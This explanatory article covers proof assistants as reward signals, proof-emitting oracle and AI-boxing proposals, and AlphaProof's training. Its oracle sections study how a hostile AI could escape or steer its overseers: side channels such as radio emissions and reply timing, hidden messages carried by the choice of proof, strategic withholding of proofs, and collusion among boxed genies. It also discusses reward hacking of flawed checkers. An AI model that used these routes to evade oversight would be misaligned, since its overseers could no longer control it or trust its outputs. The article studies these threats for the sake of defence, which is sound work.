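# Proof assistants as reward signals for neural theorem provers

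## What a proof assistant checks, and how the check becomes a reward

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that lets people write theorems and proofs as code and checks whether each proof is valid. The textbook for Lean distinguishes between finding a proof and verifying one that already exists. Proof assistants were developed mainly for verification, but since about 2020 researchers have also used the checker's results to train neural networks to find proofs. Such a network, alone or combined with a search procedure, is called a prover. It writes formal proofs, the checker accepts or rejects them, and training makes the prover more likely to write proofs that the checker accepts.

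This arrangement resembles an older AI safety proposal, in which people isolate a powerful AI and let out only machine-checked proofs. Neural theorem provers now provide some evidence about how safe and useful such an AI would be. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what the checker checks, as a very small theorem can show.

### One small theorem

The theorem is "P and Q implies Q and P". Its formal statement, meaning the theorem in the proof assistant's own language and without its proof, looks like this in Lean:

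```
theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p
```

`Prop` is Lean's name for the collection of all propositions, so the part in parentheses reads "let p and q be any two propositions". The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Here is the same theorem with a proof attached:

```
theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact And.right h
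  · exact And.left h
```

Each line after `by` is a tactic, a command that advances the proof by a step. The proof starts with one goal, p ∧ q → q ∧ p. The tactic `intro h` assumes the left-hand side, names that assumption h, and leaves the goal q ∧ p. Next, `apply And.intro` uses the rule that a proof of A and a proof of B make a proof of A ∧ B, which splits the goal into two goals, q and p. The last two lines close these goals with the right half and the left half of h, respectively. No goals remain, so the proof is finished. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a set of lecture slides, compares this process to a game in which the goals and assumptions are the board and the tactics are the moves.

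The script is only a recipe, however. As Lean's *Tactics* explains, tactics are instructions for building a proof term, the complete proof object. The script above builds this one (leaving out the arguments p and q):

```
fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

A person could have typed the term directly instead of using tactics, which would be quicker for a theorem this small. For a serious theorem, the term can be enormous, and hardly anybody would want to write it by hand.

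### What the kernel does with the term

Lean treats a proposition as a type and its proofs as members of that type, roughly as 3 is a member of the type of natural numbers. A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* uses this idea to treat checking a proof as checking that an expression has the right type, which programming languages have done for decades.

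Lean's kernel, a small core program, makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. It works out the type of the term, starting with its innermost parts. The assumption h has type p ∧ q, so `And.right h` has type q and `And.left h` has type p. Applying `And.intro` to them in that order gives something of type q ∧ p, and wrapping the whole in `fun h =>` gives a function of type p ∧ q → q ∧ p. The kernel then compares this type with the statement and accepts the proof because they match.

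Now swap the two halves and write `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`. The type comes out as p ∧ q → p ∧ q. That is a perfectly good proof of something, just not of this theorem, and the kernel rejects it. (The comparison does allow for computation. The kernel counts 2 + 2 and 4 as equal, because the one reduces to the other.)

Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the software that surrounds the kernel. A parser turns characters into a syntax tree. An elaborator expands abbreviations, fills in details the user left out, runs the tactics, and passes the resulting term to the kernel. A compiler turns Lean programs into executable code, but ordinary proofs do not need it. The elaborator is large, and users can extend it. De Moura counts more than 50,000 lines of extensions from mathematicians alone. None of this code has to be correct for a proof to be trustworthy, because if a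 buggy tactic builds a bad term, the kernel rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, calls tactics untrusted code for this reason.

By the same reasoning, a person who relies on the theorem need not trust the neural network that wrote the tactic script, even if nobody understands how the network works. But the parser and the elaborator also translate the *statement* into the form that the kernel uses, and the kernel cannot check whether that form matches what the human meant.

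### Why checking is cheap

The kernel can check a proof term without searching, because the term names the rule used at every step and what the rule applies to, and the elaborator has already worked out whatever the author left implicit. Finding the term does require search. If a proof takes 20 tactics and there are 50 plausible tactics to try at each point, there are about 10³⁴ possible scripts, while checking any one of them takes 20 steps.

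The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark hosted on Lean's website, measures how long proof checkers take. In late November 2026, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time to re-check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which hundreds of people spent years writing. The fastest independent checker (a separately written program that re-checks proofs exported from Lean) took 63 seconds. These times exclude running the tactics that built the proof terms, so a training run needs more time per proof than re-checking alone takes.

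Checking can also be slow, because comparing two types can involve a long computation. According to Lean's documentation, someone can deliberately construct a term on which the type checker never stops. Any practical set-up therefore needs a time limit.

### Axioms, sorry and Mathlib

A proof term can use axioms as well as definitions and theorems that Lean has already processed. An axiom is a proposition that somebody declares to be true without proof. The kernel does not check whether an axiom is sensible, so an accepted proof shows only that its conclusion follows from the axioms it uses. Lean's *Axioms* gives the example of declaring `False` as an axiom, after which the kernel accepts a one-line proof that 2 = 5.

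Three axioms are standard in Lean, and between them they support ordinary mathematical practice:

- `propext`, formally (a ↔ b) → a = b. If two propositions each imply the other, they are equal, so a proof may replace one with the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound`, formally r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b. If a relation r links a and b, then a and b become the same object once a mathematician decides to ignore the differences that r ignores. Course notes from the Lean Forward project point out that the integers and the real numbers come from this construction. The pairs (2, 5) and (3, 6), read as subtractions, both become the integer −3.
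- `Classical.choice`, formally Nonempty α → α. From the bare fact that a type has some member, this axiom produces a member, with no indication of which one. The law of excluded middle (every proposition is either true or false) follows with its help.

The little theorem about "and" needs none of them.

Another axiom, `sorryAx`, exists to support unfinished proofs. People rarely write long proofs from top to bottom, so Lean offers the word `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. The placeholder uses `sorryAx`, which supplies a member of any type and can therefore prove anything. A finished proof must not depend on it. Lean prints a warning where `sorry` occurs, but its reference manual notes that the double check marks the editor puts beside a proved theorem also appear when the theorem relies on an unfinished lemma. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends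 on, directly or indirectly, so the list includes `sorryAx` if any part of the proof is missing. It also reveals proofs that trust the compiler's result for a calculation, which in versions up to 4.28.0 depend on an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`.

Most of what a real proof cites comes from Mathlib. De Moura put its size in March 2026 at more than 200,000 theorems and 2.2 million lines of code, from over 750 contributors, with human review of additions. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes it as covering most of an undergraduate degree, much of graduate school and some research topics. When workshop participants formalized the prime number theorem (a result on how the primes thin out among large numbers), the result was already about a century old, but the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) argues that the lemmas they added along the way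 remain available to everyone who comes later. Provers can cite Mathlib's facts in their attempts, and a network can learn what Lean looks like from its large body of human-written proofs before receiving any reward.

### The verdict as a number

Turning the check into a reward takes one line. For a formal statement x and an attempt y,

R(x, y) = 1 if the checker accepts y as a proof of x from permitted axioms, and 0 otherwise.

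The permitted axioms are normally the standard three. It is equally important to check that the attempt proves x itself, because an attempt is code and can do other things. It could prove an easier theorem under the same name, or change the notation so that x means something else. For checking purposes, Lean's manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" input, and it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes x in a trusted file. Comparator builds the attempt inside a sandbox, exports the proof term, checks it with the kernel, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

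A proof attempt can get a reward of 0 for many reasons, including a false step, an unfinished proof, a typing error, or a valid proof that exceeded the time limit, so a 0 is not evidence that x is false. To show that x is false, a prover has to get a reward of 1 on the negation of x.

Reinforcement learning uses this reward to train the prover. A policy, here the neural network, makes attempts, and training adjusts the network so that rewarded attempts become more likely. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy produces attempt y when given statement x. The average reward on x is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all attempts y. Since R is always 0 or 1, this sum is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and training moves the network's parameters in the direction that raises it. In the plainest version of the method, each accepted attempt becomes more likely, and rejected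 attempts become less likely because the probabilities must still add up to one, so the network learns nothing from a statement on which every attempt fails. If the policy proves x once in a million tries and gets a hundred tries, every reward will almost certainly be zero. Much of the engineering in provers goes into avoiding this situation.

### How this differs from other rewards

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings, where people score or compare answers and training favors the kind that scores well. These ratings measure what people thought of an answer. If a forty-line proof reads smoothly but contains an error, the rater may well miss it, and a policy trained on such ratings learns to write proofs that read smoothly, whether or not they are correct. A confident tone doesn't affect the kernel's check. Human ratings also take human time for every attempt, and a training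 run may need millions of attempts.

Another common reward for mathematics compares the final answer with a known one. This is automatic and takes little compute, but it doesn't check the reasoning. If the problem is to find the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7, a blind guess among the seven possibilities earns full reward one time in seven. The method also needs a known answer, so it can't be used on problems of the form "prove that…". Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, give this as a reason for working in Lean, which can verify proofs even when there is no reference solution.

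In exchange, R applies to fewer tasks, because it requires a formal statement, whereas raters can also judge a poem or a piece of medical advice. R also ignores the quality of a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable, so an elegant proof and a dreadful one both earn 1. Finally, R is useful only if x is the right statement. Stanford University's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof that hardly anyone can audit line by line. With the proof in Lean, a person still has to confirm only that the formal statement expresses the theorem, which is far less work than reading the proof.

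### Filter, feedback, training signal

People use the same check in three ways, and they are easy to run together.

The check can be used to filter finished output. If each of a prover's attempts independently has a 1 percent chance of being correct, 500 attempts have a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one valid proof, and the checker can find it without anyone reading the rest. Mathematicians also use the check on their own work. Taylor, who says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, had two joint papers verified in Lean within a month of a colleague suggesting, in February 2026, that language models could write the code. More than a dozen people in his research community have since verified papers the same way.

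When the check is used as feedback during a proof attempt, Lean returns more than pass or fail. If the small proof above had used `And.left h` where the goal was q, the error message would have given the expression's type as p and the expected type as q. A human or a language model can read that and try again. De Moura reports working this way with Anthropic's Claude in his code editor, where Lean displays errors and unsolved goals as the proof develops.

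Filtering and feedback don't change the network's parameters, so information from an error message is lost unless someone puts it back into the prompt. Using the check as a training signal changes the parameters, and the changes carry over to new theorems. AlphaProof combines all of these uses. Its search uses the new goals Lean returns after every tactic, and the outcomes Lean verifies are used to train the network.

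The difference matters most when the checker has a flaw. In a filter, the flaw lets through only the bad proofs that happen to trigger it, which may be very few. In training, an attempt that exploits the flaw gets the same reward of 1 as a valid proof, so the next round contains more attempts like it. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a flaw in how it is computed, without doing the intended task. De Moura's slides quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants proof assistants to be free of backdoors "because reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors."

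## The proof-emitting oracle in earlier AI-safety proposals

Around 2010, a decade before provers began to learn from a checker's verdicts, AI safety researchers were discussing proof checkers as a security barrier. They imagined an AI far more capable than any human, whose builders had got its goals wrong, and asked whether people could still get anything useful out of it. One answer is a proof-emitting oracle, an isolated AI allowed to output only a proof of a theorem that people chose in advance. A checker verifies the proof so that no person has to read it.

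### Oracles and boxes

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) distinguishes two meanings of "oracle". In AI safety, the word usually means a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. It can also mean a component that a larger system consults about a single subject, as a program might call a calculator. Sarma and Hay call this a domain-specific oracle.

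Boxing means trying to make an AI safer by limiting how it can affect the outside world. According to *Boxed AI*, an entry on the AI-safety reference site Arbital, the central difficulty is finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate people but that still carries information important enough to change large events.

An oracle needs a box because it can act on the world through its answers. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2012 paper Sarma and Hay quote, warned that an advanced oracle could guess each user's weaknesses, promise an end to poverty or disease, and exploit rivalries between institutions. Researchers have suggested precautions such as resetting the oracle after every question, so that it cannot build up a long manipulation, or allowing it to answer only "yes" or "no". According to the wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the 2012 paper cautiously concluded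 that oracles are probably safer than AIs that can act freely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), however, wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimizer that doesn't share human values is very scary, even if it only wants to answer questions.

### Narrowing the output to one bit

The best-known description of a proof-emitting oracle comes at the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, in which Alice keeps proposing safer question-answering AIs and Bob keeps finding flaws in them.

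Alice starts with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that this is only as safe as the builders' ability to give the AI that goal and no other, and that "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to formalize. He adds that a working genie, an AI that carries out instructions in the world, could protect people from other dangerous AIs, which an oracle can't do directly. If the oracle were only 0.01 percent safer than the genie, Bob says, it would not be worth giving up that protection.

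So Alice adds physical isolation. The computer sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that currents in the transistors also produce radio waves, so a clever enough AI might transmit messages by choosing which computations to run. Alice then puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware.

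Yudkowsky left the rest of the dialogue as rough notes. Bob says the AI can manipulate the human who reads its answers, so Alice decides not to tell it about humans. Bob replies that it could deduce a great deal from its own code. Alice then limits the answer to a few bits, and Bob objects that the timing of the reply can also carry information. If the AI can reply at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, its choice of moment carries ten more bits, however short the reply is. Alice responds by fixing the time of the reply.

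Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI, which needs only a one-bit answer. Bob still objects because nobody can check the answer, and a hostile AI could name whichever policy makes a later hostile AI more likely. Alice assumes that the AI cannot coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet, but Bob thinks it can.

Bob therefore wants a reason to believe the AI's output, as well as a narrow channel for it. Alice's last proposal provides that reason by having the AI output proofs of predetermined theorems in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard list of axioms from which most of ordinary mathematics can be derived. The proofs go into a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work", but adds that it is now useless.

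### The argument for safety

Yudkowsky doesn't write out why the final design would be safe, but the argument needs five premises:

1. People fix the theorem before the AI runs.
2. Only the verifier's verdict leaves the box, at a time that people set in advance.
3. The verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, and no input can make it do anything other than check proofs.
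4. The AI has no other way of acting on the world.
5. Whatever people do with the verdict is harmless.

The conclusion is that running the AI is safe even if it is hostile and far more intelligent than the people using it.

The premise that only the verdict leaves matters because even a valid proof can carry a message. A theorem usually has a huge number of valid proofs, and an AI can send a message through which one it picks. If a proof contains ten places where two steps could go in either order, those places alone can encode ten bits, and a proof thousands of pages long can encode far more. The verdict can't carry such a message, because every valid proof produces the same 1.

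The AI can influence the output only when it has found a proof, which it can submit or withhold. Without one, a hostile AI and a helpful one both produce a 0, so a 1 deserves more trust than a 0. In *Safe but useless*, an entry last edited in June 2016, Yudkowsky writes that people could very likely trust a report that the theorem is provable, but that an untrusted superintelligence could strategically keep quiet about a theorem it had proved.

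An AI's choices about which proofs to withhold add up over many questions, although a single choice seems unlikely to matter much. An AI that can prove ten theorems can produce any of 1,024 patterns of verdicts by withholding some of the proofs, and with 8,000 theorems it could in principle send a kilobyte. The premise that using the verdict is harmless must therefore cover everything people do in response to the whole series of verdicts, including which theorem they ask about next.

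Commenters on a 2010 post by the researcher Paul Christiano already disagreed about whether the verifier could be free of bugs. One asked when anybody had last released complicated, critical software without bugs. Another answered that proof checking is simple and that checkers free of bugs and exploits already existed. A more careful estimate in the same thread started at a 99.9 percent chance of an error-free checker, assuming that very good code has one error per million lines. The commenter lowered the estimate after seeing evidence that one error per 10,000 lines was more realistic.

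### The argument for uselessness

Bob complains because he wants what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal achievement, something that by itself gets the world out of danger from advanced AI, at least for a time. Faster scientific progress doesn't count unless it leads to that. Alice gives the example of asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was unproved when Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue. Bob asks how that would save the world.

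His case has three premises:

1. In the work that matters, the hard part is finding the right theorem, and proving it is comparatively easy.
2. General progress in mathematics does not decide whether the world gets through the arrival of advanced AI.
3. Letting the AI propose theorems would give it back a rich channel for influencing people.

Alice first defends the machine by saying it could advance mathematics in general. Bob replies that when an exciting project isn't pivotal, people often promote it by saying it adds one more thing to a big pool.

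Alice calls this unfair, since the machine could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years. Bob doesn't dispute the figure, but answers that in MIRI's experience the hard part is thinking up the theorems. He says it has "basically never happened" that MIRI's researchers knew exactly which theorem they wanted but were unsure whether it was provable, except for perhaps seven days at a time. If MIRI had owned the machine for its whole history, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by only a week or a month.

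To fix this weakness, Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems, for example by showing the form of a tiling agent (roughly, an AI that can build successors it has good reason to trust). Bob thinks this undoes the safety argument, because the AI would be handing over the outline of a framework for building AI, together with a proof of something about it. Even if the proof were valid, the framework could still contain a trap that nobody had thought to exclude.

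If people choose the theorems, the machine helps only with the easy part, but letting the machine choose them violates one of the three premises, that people fix the theorem. In *Safe but useless*, Yudkowsky compares the result to safety scissors wrapped in so much foam rubber that they can cut only clay, and he gives a rock as his ideal model of a safe but useless agent.

The claim in both entries is that nobody *knows* how to save the world with such a machine, which is weaker than saying that it can't be done. Yudkowsky therefore argues that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should say exactly how they would use it, because in his view the attempt often shows that the plan is either unsafe or pointless.

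### Christiano's box and Christiano's genies

Other authors expected to get more from the AI. Christiano's first attempt, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), is mostly about the premise that the AI can act only through its output. It replaces the chamber on the Moon with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The AI runs in encrypted form, and its output is encrypted too. Without the secret key, no efficient test can distinguish the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program. If the AI could detectably affect its surroundings, for instance through heat or radio waves, the effect would reveal which program was running, which would amount to breaking the encryption.

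Christiano places an automatic arbiter inside the box with the AI. In his example, people ask the AI to design a friendly AI, one that is safe for humanity, in a form the arbiter can certify. They then decrypt one bit, which tells them whether the design passed. If it did, they run the new AI and decrypt its output. He admits that the encryption schemes of the time were very inefficient, and that the computer holding the secret key might leak it through radiation.

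Readers objected that the arbiter's test was the real problem. One thought it very unlikely that people could ever verify the friendliness of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano agreed that certification was probably incredibly difficult, though likely easier than finding a friendly AI from scratch, and turned to a more general use. If a problem has a unique answer that a program can check, people can release the answer once it passes, because the AI could not influence what it was. If there are several answers, the AI gains some influence by choosing one.

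The second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), tries to remove that influence. Christiano imagines a genie in a bottle that hates humanity but cares even more about its own fate. After exactly ten minutes, a filter reports yes or no on whether the genie has submitted a valid proof. If the answer is yes, the owner releases the genie into another world. Otherwise, the owner destroys it and conjures up a new one. The genie cannot get a false yes past the filter, so it can be dishonest only by withholding a proof it has, in which case the owner destroys it.

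With enough genies, the owner can recover the proof itself. The owner asks the first genie for a proof of length 1, the next for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0 and, if the answer is no, for one beginning with 1. Each further bit takes at most two questions. The result is the shortest proof that the genies could find, and the first in dictionary order among those of that length, so no genie chose which proof the owner received.

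For a proof a trillion bits long, this would take far too many questions, so Christiano sketches a faster method that needs about 80. The owner first finds the right length in about 40 questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. The owner then adds random constraints, each satisfied by about half of all candidate proofs. If N valid proofs exist, about N/2ᵏ of them survive k constraints. The owner uses another 40 or so questions to find the k that leaves about one proof, and the last genie may send that proof in full, because nothing else would pass the checks.

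Christiano strongly suspected that this power would make friendly AI "astronomically easier" if people used it very carefully. In the same post, he cautioned that boxing is not a good idea and said he would much prefer never to come near an unfriendly superintelligence.

The scheme depends on every genie putting its own survival first. Commenters replied that the genies might coordinate without communicating, because each can work out what the others would do in the same position. For example, they might all settle on the first proof in dictionary order that contains some harmful message. A genie that could supply a shorter, harmless proof would then stay silent and accept destruction, and later genies would say yes only where that answer leads toward the harmful proof. Christiano argued at first that no genie would make this sacrifice, since nothing the others did could make up for its destruction.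 He later wrote in a note on the post that the scheme doesn't work at all, though he thought the earlier post on cryptographic boxes had held up surprisingly well.

### Short answers and collusion

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) addresses the same difficulty for oracles that don't prove anything. It assumes that the AI gets the highest possible reward for escaping and that, if it can say anything, at least one possible answer will get it released. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe, in the extreme case just yes or no. Unlike the ZF oracle's bit, the answer comes without a proof, so people judge it by what happens afterwards and reward the oracle accordingly. The reward must also be episodic, meaning the oracle cares only about its next answer and gains nothing by setting up a later one.

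Suppose people are confident that no 5-bit message can be dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Each half comes from a safe list of 32 messages, but nobody has shown that all 1,024 combinations are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if people can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. If people can only check the two halves together, each oracle can deliver its part of a dangerous message, and both can benefit from the resulting escape.

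By this standard, Christiano's procedure is weak when the genie answers no. The owner can verify a yes at once by checking the proof that comes with it, but after a no has to carry on without knowing whether the genie failed to find a proof or withheld one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, takes away the motive for manipulation and leaves the length of the answer alone. It is meant for predictions. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time the oracle gets a reward of zero and people read the answer after it has shut down. In symbols,

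R = I · S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity that people asked about, S is a score that is highest on average when o is the best estimate of F, and I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 otherwise. All the reward comes from cases in which no human reads the answer, so an answer designed to manipulate a reader earns nothing extra.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts a world in which nobody heard the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the result, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error went to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke expected both of their designs to be safe and useful for systems of any ability, including superintelligence, as long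 as the tasks stay episodic and people take precautions when they use several oracles.

### Fischer's interactive-proof oracle

Fischer (2022), in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, goes back to verified answers and tries to put a proof behind the no as well as the yes. A small example shows why this matters. Engineers want a design that meets a formal specification, and they write designs as strings of four bits. Unknown to them, exactly three designs work: 0110, 1011 and 1100. They want the first one in dictionary order, and they ask:

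- Does a working design start with 0? Yes, so the first bit is 0.
- Does one start with 00? No, so the second bit is 1.
- Does one start with 010? No, so the third bit is 1.
- Does one start with 0110? Yes, and the design is complete.

Four questions give four bits, and n questions give an n-bit design if the engineers know that a working design of that length exists. A 1,000-bit design takes 1,000 questions, whereas trying candidates one at a time could mean testing roughly 10³⁰¹ of them.

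Now suppose that the box can verify only a yes, and that the engineers treat silence as a no. An AI that prefers 1100 stays silent on the first question, so the engineers conclude that the design starts with 1 and ask about 10. The AI stays silent again, so they move on to 11, and after two honest answers they have 1100. This design meets the specification, but the AI chose it, and it could have steered the engineers to any of the three working designs.

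If the AI must also prove every "no" answer, the trick fails, because it cannot prove that no working design starts with 0 when one does. It can only answer truthfully or leave the question unanswered. If it doesn't answer, the engineers stop, so they get either 0110 or no design at all.

Proving a yes is easy, since the design itself is the evidence. To prove a no, the AI has to rule out every design with a given beginning, and nobody knows a general way to keep ordinary proofs of such claims short. Fischer therefore uses interactive proofs, in which the prover and the verifier exchange messages and the verifier asks random questions. In a standard example, a verifier who cannot see colors has one red ball and one green ball. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them in place at random, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. A prover who can see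 the difference is always right. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and would answer correctly in all 20 rounds about one time in a million.

Complexity theorists have shown that a fast verifier with private random choices can check answers to every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They include confirming a "no" answer in the design example and determining perfect play in many generalized board games. Fischer's oracle keeps the exchange between prover and verifier inside the box and releases only the verified result.

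Fischer was cautious about what people could achieve with it, and graded the possible uses by whether they were feasible and whether they would be pivotal:

| Use | Feasible? | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding software vulnerabilities, breaking ciphers | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
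| Finding better components for the AI itself | Probably | No |
| Finding AI designs that people can interpret | Unclear | Maybe |

Nanotechnology is an uncertain case mainly because someone would first have to specify mathematically what they wanted, and Fischer didn't know how hard that would be. This is another form of Bob's point about finding the right theorem. Fischer also didn't know how much extra work the protocol would require of the AI.

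An AI can still withhold an answer, since people cannot rule out that the question was too hard. It might lead people toward a plan of its own by choosing which questions to answer. Fischer called this a potentially fatal obstacle and suggested two partial remedies. People could run different AIs on questions of varying difficulty and look for suspicious failures, or commit in advance to which question follows each result. The second remedy may leave them without any plan good enough to be pivotal.

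The method also requires an entirely mathematical question. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) loosens this requirement by giving single-prover interactive proofs for computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgment or the web. In one of its two settings, the result must stay the same even if a small share of the source's answers are wrong.

### A mathematics oracle as a component

Sarma and Hay were less ambitious and focused on domain-specific oracles. They expected mathematical software to become powerful over several decades and to become part of more general AI systems. They worried that a superintelligent system might exploit flaws in its mathematical component, for instance by giving users answers that are hard to verify.

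Such flaws exist in computer algebra systems, the programs that solve equations and integrals symbolically. One such system gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1). This is right except when n = −1, where the formula divides by zero and the correct answer is the logarithm of x. Proof assistants are far stricter, but they tended to be weak at routine algebra. Sarma and Hay describe a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upward, which needed both kinds of program. The proof assistant Isabelle handled the induction, and the algebra system Maple expanded (x+1)⁵.

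A combined system is only as reliable as its weaker half, so Sarma and Hay wanted proof checkers for such combinations. They expected this to improve safety because an AI would have fewer loopholes to exploit and researchers could use the same tools to prove that other parts of an AI work correctly. They described the projects as achievable, with some suitable for undergraduates, and did not claim that the work would solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

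## Rewarding single steps: how AlphaProof was trained

The proposals for a proof-emitting oracle assume an AI that can already prove hard theorems. AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, acquired much of that ability by practicing against Lean. In July 2024 it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

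DeepMind finished the version of AlphaProof that attempted the Olympiad in July 2024, so its results are more than two years old. The name now also refers to newer systems. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes AlphaProof Code, a set of agents that verify software, and other agents now call AlphaProof as a tool. The 2024 system was a specialized prover that built its proofs one tactic at a time.

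Working in single steps reduces the chance that every attempt fails and the network learns nothing. Lean responds to every tactic, so a search procedure can drop a failed step and try another. AlphaProof combines this search with a very large supply of practice problems, many easy enough to solve early in training.

### States, tactics and a reward of −1

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Hubert and colleagues treat proving in Lean as a single-player game. The state is the set of open goals and the assumptions available for each, and an action is a single tactic. The network reads the state and writes the tactic as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new state. An attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the attempt uses up its computing budget.

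Each tactic receives a reward of −1. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a state four tactics from the end has a return of −4, and a higher return means a shorter proof. There is no bonus for success. Instead, the network learns only from attempts that Lean has verified.

A different rule applies when a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs. The return at the split is the minimum over the branches, which is the return of the longest one. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into two branches, one needing 3 more tactics and the other 5. The return before the split is

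−1 + min(−3, −5) = −6.

Adding the branches would give −1 − 3 − 5 = −9, which counts every tactic in the proof. Under the minimum rule, the four-tactic proof of "P and Q implies Q and P" has a return of −3 because its last two tactics close separate goals.

Hubert and colleagues call the sum a natural alternative, but they chose the minimum because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. For example, a split into branches of 4 and 4 tactics has a return of −5, while a split into branches of 1 and 6 has a return of −7, even though the second proof is one tactic shorter.

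### Two dangerous axioms

After a split, AlphaProof's Lean environment copies the state for each subgoal and leaves only that subgoal open in the copy. It closes the others with a private axiom called `internalSorry`, which, like `sorry`, can close any goal.

A second private axiom, (α → False) → α, supports disproofs. It lets the environment replace the goal α with the goal of refuting α, while still giving Lean a proof object of the expected type.

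Either axiom would invalidate any finished proof that used it. If α is `False`, the second axiom proves `False`, and every statement follows from that. The search therefore runs in a version of Lean in which false theorems have proofs, so the standard Lean program re-checks every proof or disproof at the end, in a file containing the complete statement. Another command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

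Hubert and colleagues also had to make Lean fast and stable enough for millions of attempts. They compiled frequently used tactics into C code, which made some of them six times faster. They limited the running time of each tactic and the size of numbers, so that no attempt could hang on an enormous calculation.

### The network and the search

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 3 billion parameters. It reads the current state and produces two kinds of output. The *policy* generates candidate tactics, six at a time. The *value* estimates the return, which is roughly how many tactics the proof still needs.

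AlphaProof builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is a tactic that leads to another state. This lets it recover from a bad tactic, which a network that wrote one tactic after another could not do. The search grows the tree through repeated simulations, each of which follows promising tactics from the original theorem to an unexplored state. The policy proposes six tactics there, Lean tries them, and the search discards the ones that fail and merges any that lead to the same state. The search then uses the value estimate for the new state to update the estimates along the path that led to it.

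At each state on the way down, the search picks the tactic a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Q(a) estimates how close tactic a brings the proof to completion. If the search estimates that k tactics remain, counting a, then Q(a) = 0.99ᵏ⁻¹, so Q(a) is 1 if a finishes the proof and shrinks as more tactics remain. N is the number of times the search has chosen any tactic at this state, and n(a) is the number of times it has chosen a. The weight p(a) comes from the policy, and c is a factor that grows slowly as the search revisits the state.

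The second term makes the search go back to tactics it has neglected. Say that a state has had 1,000 visits, which makes c about 0.27, and set p(a) to 1 for simplicity. Tactic A seems to need 5 steps and has had 950 of the visits. Tactic B seems to need 20 steps and has had only 50. The scores are:

- A: 0.96 + 0.01 = 0.97
- B: 0.83 + 0.17 = 1.00

The search tries B next, even though A looks better. If B turns out to be as long as it seemed, its score falls with further visits and the search returns to A.

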